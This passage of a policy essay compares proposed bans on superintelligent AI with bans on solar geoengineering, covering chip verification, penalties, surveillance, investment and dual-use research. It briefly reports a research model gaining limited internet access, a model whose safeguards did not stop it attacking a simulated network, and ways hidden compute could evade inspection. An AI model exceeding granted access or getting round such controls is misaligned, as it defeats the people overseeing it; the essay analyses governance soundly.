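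Each country would first register its chips, listing their location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and would update the list every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared sites, using them remotely if necessary. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, since someone might otherwise report a chip as scrap and then repair it.

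New chips would be monitored in the factory. A handful of companies dominate the supply chain, which makes this easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's unusual status complicates monitoring, but the island already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft proposes a similar arrangement. Chips that are already unaccounted for are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

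Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. Running a finished model for customers, which engineers call inference, would stay legal, but large-scale training would not. Inspectors could watch the power use and network traffic, install cameras, require operators to declare each job, and rerun a sample of jobs to check the declarations. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more data to pass between chips than inference does, so slow cables would severely hamper training while still allowing inference. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

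The chips might eventually report on themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions of this mechanism would take two to five years to develop. Until then, people would have to be on site, because a skilled owner could defeat the security features in existing chips.

A developer who wanted to train a model between the two limits would submit the code and data in advance. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, partly because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

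Research is the hardest thing to verify because it can happen on a whiteboard. The draft would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, which is few enough to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group working on a quite different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

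For secret projects, the draft relies on national spy agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice and the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. Although that is quick by arms control standards, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could complete eight runs at the legal ceiling in that time. The same site would need about four months for a run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the estimated total for Grok 4, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching it.

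Challenge inspections are the draft treaty's strongest check, but each one needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States and China, the two members most able to cheat, could therefore veto inspections of their own sites. Both countries would still have their own intelligence operations and could act on what they found.

### How better methods wear the limits down

Even if all of this worked and nobody ever trained a model above the ceiling, the ceiling would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to get more from each operation. If training efficiency doubles every *d* months, a run at ceiling *C* after *t* months is equivalent to a run of *C* × 2^(*t*/*d*) at the treaty's start.

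The draft's ceiling is 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required computation, which makes the doubling time, *d*, about 7.6 months. That estimate dates from 2024 and is based on models released up to 2023, before AI did much of the laboratories' own research, so the present rate could well be faster. A research ban that partly worked would slow it. The table therefore also includes half and roughly three times the estimated doubling time. The last column gives the time until a legal run would be equivalent to a run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at the start of the treaty.

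| Efficiency doubles every | Ceiling after 1 year is worth | After 3 years | After 5 years | Worth a run of Grok 4's size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 months | 9 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 years |
| 24 months | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 18 years |

Under the middle estimate, the ceiling would keep developers below the 2025 frontier for less than six years. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades, which would require further cuts even at the slow rate in the bottom row.

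The treaty's technical body could lower the limit to hold the permitted level of ability constant. In an emergency, its director could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. But a lower limit is harder to enforce. On the middle estimate, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years, which is below the level at which the draft now starts monitoring. A cluster of 16 chips could exceed that limit in three days and a single H100 could exceed it in seven weeks. The draft includes no plan to ever register single chips.

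Past progress has also been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention might come with no warning to inspectors, especially if its inventors kept quiet about it.

This is why the draft restricts research, which its drafters call "normally a bad idea". Without the restrictions, they say, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because limits on chips only delay the danger, and only limits on research could make the delay last. The restrictions might also work better than the historical trend suggests, because developers have often used very large training runs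 to show that new methods work, and the treaty would stop those runs. But a treaty that depends on nobody finding a better method for 20 years is much more fragile than one that depends on counting chips.

A breach of an aerosol ban, by contrast, would remain detectable as technology improves. Better aircraft would make spraying cheaper, and better particles might reduce the tonnage, but cooling the whole planet would still require putting a lot of material into the sky, where other countries could see it.

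### Models already in circulation

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware copy the model, run it and train it further, and governments cannot recall those copies by passing a law later.

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many. The draft accepts that people will go on using these models, but sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training to stop people from improving them much.

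The limit on improving old models looks easy to break. By the arithmetic that Scher and colleagues use, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that anyone may keep unregistered, would reach that limit of 10²³ operations in about 73 days. It would take two years to reach the main ceiling, which applies to new models, so restricting cluster size protects that ceiling fairly well but barely protects the lower limit. A small group could download a strong model, train it for three months in a rented office, and never appear on a register. Halving the permitted cluster to eight chips, which the draft mentions as a possibility, would only double the time.

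Somebody might also improve a published model without training it. Better prompting, or a better way of having many copies work together, leaves the weights unchanged, so the training limits would not cover it. When the draft appeared, its drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by being used. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take "more invasive measures". AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and each new set of published weights puts more of that ability beyond the reach of inspectors. A treaty signed today would probably need the more invasive measures.

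Solar geoengineering has no close equivalent. A published design for a spraying aircraft can also spread freely, but anyone who downloads it still has to build the aircraft.

### Penalties on paper

The non-use agreement states no penalties for a government that breaks its commitments. Two years later, Gupta and colleagues suggested some options, which nobody has yet negotiated. A treaty could require a state to stop the breach and pay for the damage, give the International Court of Justice power to settle disputes, or refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly or Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. National laws implementing the treaty could impose fines and perhaps criminal charges on companies that carried out forbidden work, and allow injured people to sue.

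According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, anyone who violated or tried to evade its pauses and prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face "the corporate death penalty". The summary does not define that phrase, which usually means that the state dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business. The new AI department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It is unclear how officials would destroy a system that met the bill's second definition and could overthrow the government.

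ControlAI's draft, which may differ from the bill that Alex Sobel introduced, goes further and is more detailed. It would allow a life sentence for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for deliberate work on automated AI research. Recklessness would be enough to convict someone of the development offence. If a developer's work had materially improved a skill such as hacking, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same figures as in Britain's Online Safety Act, which governs social media. They would face further daily fines if they carried on. A convicted company would also forfeit its model weights, code and hardware, which the court would normally order to be destroyed.

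The draft's powers before any conviction matter more, since a prosecution would come too late if someone had already built a superintelligence. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to a model and test it without the developer watching, so that nobody could train the next model to pass. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop a particular activity if they reasonably believed that it was breaking the law and adding to the danger. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could also halt work at a company that had broken no rule, for up to six months at a time, if a dangerous capability was approaching a level that threatened national security. The draft also protects whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents. It binds the government too, so the Ministry of Defence could not build what private companies are forbidden to build.

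Whether such prison sentences would deter someone depends on what that person expects the project to achieve. An engineer who thinks it will probably fail, or produce only a somewhat better chatbot, has good reason to fear 20 years in prison. But someone convinced that it will produce a controllable superintelligence may expect that no court will be able to punish them. The penalties would probably work best on ordinary staff, investors and suppliers, whose help any large project needs.

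Governments would have months or years to respond to the first solar geoengineering flights, because cooling builds up slowly. But forcing a large programme to stop after a decade would cause termination shock, the rapid warming that researchers fear. Sanctions would therefore need to take effect while the fleet was still small enough to ground safely.

### Surveillance and force

The MIRI draft calls for tracking chips, recording what data centres do, and following the careers of researchers who have committed no offence. A state with these powers could turn them on its critics. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of the plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but reply that the present course would concentrate power even more. They add that governments already do much of this. The United States inspects nuclear plants, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear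 research. Narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about how officials use them would reduce the danger.

The comparison with the present course will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a harm that might never happen. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. American law treats information on how to make nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private, but Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A rule against publishing better ways to train AI would affect many more people, and they would challenge it in court.

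The efficiency figures make the objection stronger. Watching a few hundred large data centres intrudes on hardly anyone's private life, but if research continued and the limits had to fall every year, inspectors would need to look at ever smaller clusters, and finally at machines in people's homes. MIRI's researchers recognise this and give it as a reason to restrict research early. Critics can reasonably answer that restricting research only moves the surveillance from computers to people.

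Members could use sanctions, and then "Protective Actions", against any country that was building a superintelligence, whether or not it belonged to the treaty. Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member taking action would have to state its target publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it left.

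Scher and colleagues argue that stating all this openly makes deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. Their precedents are the hacking of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. They also cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its programme through years of UN sanctions. It is hard to believe that the United States would bomb a data centre near Shanghai, or that China would bomb one in Texas, so the threat is unlikely to deter either country.

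The draft's commentary mentions a gentler substitute for that case. The two countries could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. A threat to destroy expensive property is more credible than a threat of war. But the switches would also let a rival government shut down much of the economy that runs on those chips, and nobody has yet built a switch that both sides would trust.

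## Commercial investment in the two technologies

A ban is easier to pass when few people lose money from it. Solar geoengineering supports a few small companies and some research programmes, and has almost no paying customers. Frontier AI has more than a billion users, and its developers include some of the most valuable companies in the world.

### The money on one scale

The Israeli-American start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles for the stratosphere and equipment to spread and monitor them. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that $60 million of this came from a single round announced in October 2025 and led by the climate investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. Other backers include Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family. Stardust describes its work as research and development,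 not deployment, and wants governments as its customers.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, has put a similar sum into the subject. Its Exploring Climate Cooling programme has £56.8 million (about $75 million) to find out whether any such method could ever work safely and under proper control. The money pays for laboratory science, a few small outdoor experiments and studies of the politics. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties in three simulated crises, each lasting two days. The players could not agree on how to govern aerosol injection in any of the three. Those playing states exploited the vague line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home.

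Charities also fund the field. In October 2026 more than 250 people, including researchers and funders, met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit organised by the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the field as becoming more public but still deeply divided, partly over money.

OpenAI alone handles far larger sums. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had overtaken it in revenue by August 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

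On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list on the stock market. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. OpenAI filed for its own listing that month, hoping for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now expects the company to be ready to list in 2027.

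| Sum | Amount | Multiple of Stardust's funding |
|---|---|---|
| Stardust, all funding to September 2026 | $75 million | 1 |
| ARIA's climate cooling programme | about $75 million | 1 |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | 170 |
| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | $34 billion | 450 |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 1,100 |

In 2025, OpenAI spent more every two days, on average, than Stardust's funding and ARIA's programme combined. The comparison is rough, because it sets money raised over several years against one year's spending or a single share sale. It also leaves out other solar geoengineering research and most of the AI industry, including the hundreds of billions of dollars a year the largest technology companies spend on data centres and equipment, so the real gap is probably wider. However, much of the AI money pays for running existing models, which the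 superintelligence statement would not stop.

The ratio is also a poor guide to what solar geoengineering would cost to deploy. By the earlier estimates, a large programme would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly what OpenAI spent in 2025. The field is small because nobody has ordered such a programme. If a large government did, the gap could narrow within a few years, and the aerospace companies building the fleet would have their own reasons to oppose a ban.

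### How investment resists a ban

Sunk costs, meaning money that nobody can recover, are in principle no reason to continue a project, but a ban can destroy the value of what the money bought. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Much of that value rests on profits that investors expect from models nobody has built yet. If news of a ban lowered the share price by 1%, shareholders would lose about $17.5 billion, more than 100 times the combined funding of Stardust and ARIA's programme. Anthropic was not yet in the S&P 500 share index when it listed, but if it joins, millions of people with pensions in index funds will own small stakes that a ban would make less valuable.

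AI chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If a chip stays competitive for five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes a tenth of its useful life. A pause that covered only training would waste less, because the owner could still use the chips to serve customers.

AI developers also earn money long before they reach superintelligence, and this income does not depend on ever reaching it. A company that makes its model somewhat better at programming can sell the improvement at once and use the revenue to help pay for the next model. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from business customers, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). A business that has built a model into its products or daily work has a reason to oppose any law that might take the model away.

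OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and Dina reports that its losses have widened since. Investors accept these losses because they expect later models to earn far more. A ban on those models would therefore threaten the company even if it could keep selling all its current products.

Companies with this much at stake also try to shape the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Hashim thinks the draft would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and fears that a weak law could block a stronger one for years. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise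 the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Jobs and tax revenue give politicians a further reason to protect the industry, but not always a strong one. A data centre employs many people during construction but few once it is running. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) counts more than 100 American communities that had imposed moratoriums on data centres by March 2026, and 12 states with proposals for statewide ones. The office was promoting a national moratorium, so it had reason to stress these numbers. Still, they suggest that many places would rather forgo the investment than accept a data centre and its effect on electricity bills.

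### A product that only governments would buy

Stardust's investors are betting that a government will decide to cool the planet, because the company will earn almost nothing from its particles otherwise. Young reports that the company has hired the Washington lobbying firm Holland & Knight as it seeks a regulatory framework and possible contracts with the US government.

Make Sunsets, the American start-up whose balloon release prompted Mexico's ban on experiments, has tried to do without governments. It sends up weather balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits". The demand does not seem to be large. In December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

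The non-use agreement could seriously damage a business like Stardust's. If governments promised never to deploy the technology, the company would lose its likely customers. If they refused to grant patents, rivals could copy its particles once they learned the formula. Ending public funding would matter less to Stardust, which is privately funded, but it could close programmes like ARIA's, whose results might make a government more willing to buy.

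All this depends on which governments sign. Patents are national, so Kenya's refusal to grant one would not affect a patent in the United States, and one rich customer might be enough for Stardust. Investors put $60 million into the company almost four years after the campaign began, despite the disapproval of hundreds of scholars. A formal promise by the United States or the European Union not to buy its technology might have deterred them.

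The same measures would have little effect on frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of the training and developers protect their most valuable property mainly by keeping it secret. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on what American companies must guard from China. His list includes model weights and "algorithmic secrets" but no patents. A government that wanted to stop this work would have to prohibit it or cut off the supply of chips.

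### Offers to slow down

The people running AI companies have nevertheless said they would like to go slower. Sanders's office collected three such remarks in its March 2026 release. Musk, who leads xAI, had said in December that, given the choice, he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would back a pause if rival companies and other countries joined it. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

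The speakers gave up nothing by making these statements. Hassabis and Amodei attached conditions that nobody had met, and Musk could have slowed at least xAI at any time.

Amodei has since gone further. In September 2026 he published an essay calling for a slower pace, and on 30 November he followed it with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As Stanton summarises them, its five principles are:

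1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model could help to build its successors.
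5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

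Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the fourth principle on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pre-training, the main run that precedes any further training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that the company would wait longer if that work was not good enough by then.

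The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when only stopping is safe. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and probably less, since Anthropic could keep using its older models for research. At 60 to 90 days each, the waits would add a year to a year and a half.

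Other critics called the proposed legislation too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts warned the legislation would still allow dangerous progress, and quotes Greg Casar as saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

OpenAI stopped more abruptly, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At its average 2025 rate, the whole company would spend about $1 billion in those 11 days, though the paused work was only part of its business. OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to stop, whereas Hassabis had wanted competitors to stop too before he would agree to a pause.

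These episodes show that a leading company can delay its most important work without a law or a treaty, but they are weak evidence that it could bear a long halt. OpenAI resumed after 11 days, and Anthropic's planned delay is about a quarter of the six months requested in the pause letter. Neither company stopped selling its existing models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. A share price can rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost them much.

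Amodei argues that commercial pressure can also favour safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This recruiting pressure could well spread a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to spread a long halt, because a company that stopped for years would have trouble recruiting people who wanted to build frontier models.

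He accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single defecting company could put the public at risk. A law binding every American developer would remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival, though not to a foreign one. It would also save each company the cost of training its next model. But it would not replace the profits that shareholders expect from future models, which a permanent ban would eliminate. A company could therefore sincerely support a slowdown for everyone and still fight a prohibition.

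Such a law may not come soon. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate after seeing in the midterm elections how unhappy voters were about AI.

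### Charges of self-interest

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. He had registered xAI in Nevada earlier that month, and he announced the company in July. Critics concluded that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up. The pause would have helped a newcomer, because the letter called for it to apply only to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A company with no model could have developed models up to that level while OpenAI waited.

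Musk had been warning about AI for almost a decade, although the timing suggests a commercial motive. The charge of commercial self-interest doesn't apply to most of the other signers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for example, were professors with no rival chatbot to launch, and Musk's signature doesn't make their reasons for a pause any better or worse.

Companies in the lead face the opposite suspicion, that they favour restrictions because they benefit from them. A slowdown that binds everybody makes it harder for those behind to catch up, and a large company can afford inspections and paperwork that might put a small one out of business. Hashim makes a different complaint about Anthropic's leaked bill, that the company put its business interests ahead of the safety concerns it professes. Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the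 sake of its mission. The six-week delay is some evidence for this. A better test would be whether Anthropic backs a law with the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends and accepts the government's power to block Anthropic's models.

Most of the financial interest in solar geoengineering favors continuing work on the technology. Amyad Spector, who helped make the case for using engineered particles as measuring tools, stands to gain if Stardust sells them. The argument may still be right, and outside scientists could check much of it if Stardust published what the particles are made of and how they behave.

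## Dual use and the benefits a ban would give up

Dual-use research serves both wanted and feared ends, so a ban on it also gives up some benefits. Biermann and colleagues expected the non-use agreement to give up few. They wrote that dual-use problems "seem limited", because officials could recognise a forbidden project by its stated aim or by its need for a public licence.

### Recognising a project by its aim

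Volcanoes are an awkward case for that test. Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), who want more field experiments, write that knowledge of solar geoengineering comes almost entirely from computer models and natural events that resemble it. One such event, the eruption of the Hunga Tonga volcano in the South Pacific, happened two days before the non-use article appeared. That week the climate economist Gernot Wagner raised the eruption on a mailing list, in the thread *calling for a Solar Geoengineering Non-use Agreement* (2022). He saw the important distinction as being between letting scientists study Tonga and letting them run even small outdoor experiments.

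The agreement would almost certainly allow the Tonga studies. But *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) counted observing volcanic eruptions as an early phase of geoengineering research, and suggested that scientists coordinate their preparations for the next one. If two teams measured the same plume, therefore, only the one that mentioned geoengineering would risk losing public money.

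Instruments also have dual uses. The Salata Institute (2024) lists the Earth's Radiation Budget initiative, run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, among the leading solar geoengineering research efforts. Much of the initiative's work is measuring particles already in the stratosphere, which ozone scientists also need to know about. Governments would want the same measurements to detect a country spraying in secret, so a ban read strictly enough to prohibit them would be harder to enforce.

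Research on brightening clouds overlaps even more with climate science. Particles from ships' exhaust brighten the clouds above them, and how strongly clouds respond to such particles is one of the larger uncertainties in climate forecasts. Researchers who spray sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef to protect the coral also learn about this response. According to the 2009 report, small releases of particles in the stratosphere would similarly show more exactly how much existing pollution cools the Earth.

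Physical scale does not separate the projects either. *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, the design paper for the cancelled Harvard flights, proposed releasing less than a kilogram of sulphuric acid per flight, which contains less sulphur than an airliner emits in a minute. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned an even more innocuous test, pumping a few dozen litres of water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground, where the water would leave as mist and evaporate. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* recounts that hardly anyone thought this risky, but the team had described it as the country's first field test of a geoengineering technology. It became a public controversy, and the researchers called it off, citing their own concerns about patents and governance.

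A rule based on stated aims therefore most restricts researchers who are open about their aims. The licence test would not help much, since other stratospheric balloons also need permission to fly.

Military research is a harder case because its aims may be secret. Between 1967 and 1972 the US Air Force seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes, which led to the treaty against hostile environmental modification. Biermann and colleagues list militarisation among their worries and cite a 2015 article by the climate scientist Alan Robock, who recalled consultants for the CIA asking whether the United States could detect another country's attempt to control its climate. A defence ministry could fund much of the relevant science as research into detection, and if it classified the work, outsiders could not read the proposal.

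Some of the campaign's supporters recognize that research is hard to separate from development. Duncan McLaren, the signer who wrote for Legal Planet, told a critical reader that there were no easy answers about where one ends and the other begins. In its 2026 reply to the UN Environment Programme, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign said that it did not want to ban atmospheric science, but warned against letting risky projects pass "under the guise of 'research'".

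Even so, "limited" is a fair description of the problem where it matters most, which is deployment. Much useful knowledge would pass the test, but somebody would still have to build the aircraft to cool the planet. A few armed forces or telecommunications companies might want a plane that can carry seven tonnes to 18 kilometres, but hardly anyone would need hundreds of them except for solar geoengineering.

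### One training run, many abilities

Stated aims are much less useful for sorting AI projects, because a general-purpose model has no single aim. Its training text covers almost everything, including chemistry, law and computer code. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes doing this jointly across "hundreds of downstream domains", with consistent gains in every one. All these abilities end up in the same weights. A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that a training run was meant to improve programming and financial research, and the regulator would still not know whether the model could break into a bank's computer systems.

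Even within a single task, people with good and bad intentions use the same abilities. A security engineer looking for a flaw in a program reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and often writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. A criminal does the same work up to that point, but then uses the exploit to attack someone instead of repairing the program.

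In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That distinction makes sense for specialised products, but a general-purpose model can both generate malware and find vulnerabilities.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

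Moonshot, a Beijing company, provided an unusually clear test of whether a developer can remove an unwanted ability from a model and keep the others. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights within two weeks. According to AsiaOne, the company said it aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily with further training. The company traced the rise to security material scattered through the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is slightly generous because someone had included security tasks in its training.

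The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model.

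| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed. But a model that can break four out of five such targets is still very capable at hacking.

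This is probably because writing an exploit mostly takes ordinary programming skills: reading unfamiliar code, working out what it will do, and trying again when something fails. A developer could presumably push the score much lower by removing more, but would eventually make the model worse at repairing software. Moonshot argues that the remaining ability is useful because organisations can run an open model on old programs that rarely get a security check.

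The result is a problem for bills that rely on developers to suppress particular skills. ControlAI's draft lists filtering training data as an example of a precaution against improving a model's ability to hack. Moonshot took that precaution, and the score still rose from 33% to 81%. The Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban systems that can hack into computers, would probably ban both the filtered and unfiltered models.

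Even the predecessor, Kimi K3, might not pass. American and British government testers set it to attack a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

A company that keeps its weights secret can also apply something like the solar campaign's purpose test to its customers, by checking who they are, monitoring their requests and cutting off those who seem to be attacking someone. Moonshot mostly gives up that option when it publishes the weights. The purpose test therefore suits the use of AI better than its development, but all the proposed bans on superintelligence apply to development.

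### Tools instead of superintelligence

Campaigners answer that people can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence. In the launch release by Hardin, the Future of Life Institute calls for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in fields such as health, energy and education. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says such tools would realise AI's benefits "far more reliably and safely", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants developers to build them rapidly.

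"Tool" could mean a specialised program or a general-purpose assistant that stays under human control, and these need different evidence.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, is the best evidence for specialised programs. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a task that could otherwise take a laboratory months or years. Biologists worldwide use its predictions, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing an email or planning a cyberattack. It also took fewer than 10²² operations to train, so the MIRI draft agreement would not even have required inspectors to monitor it. A ban on large general-purpose training runs could leave work like this alone.

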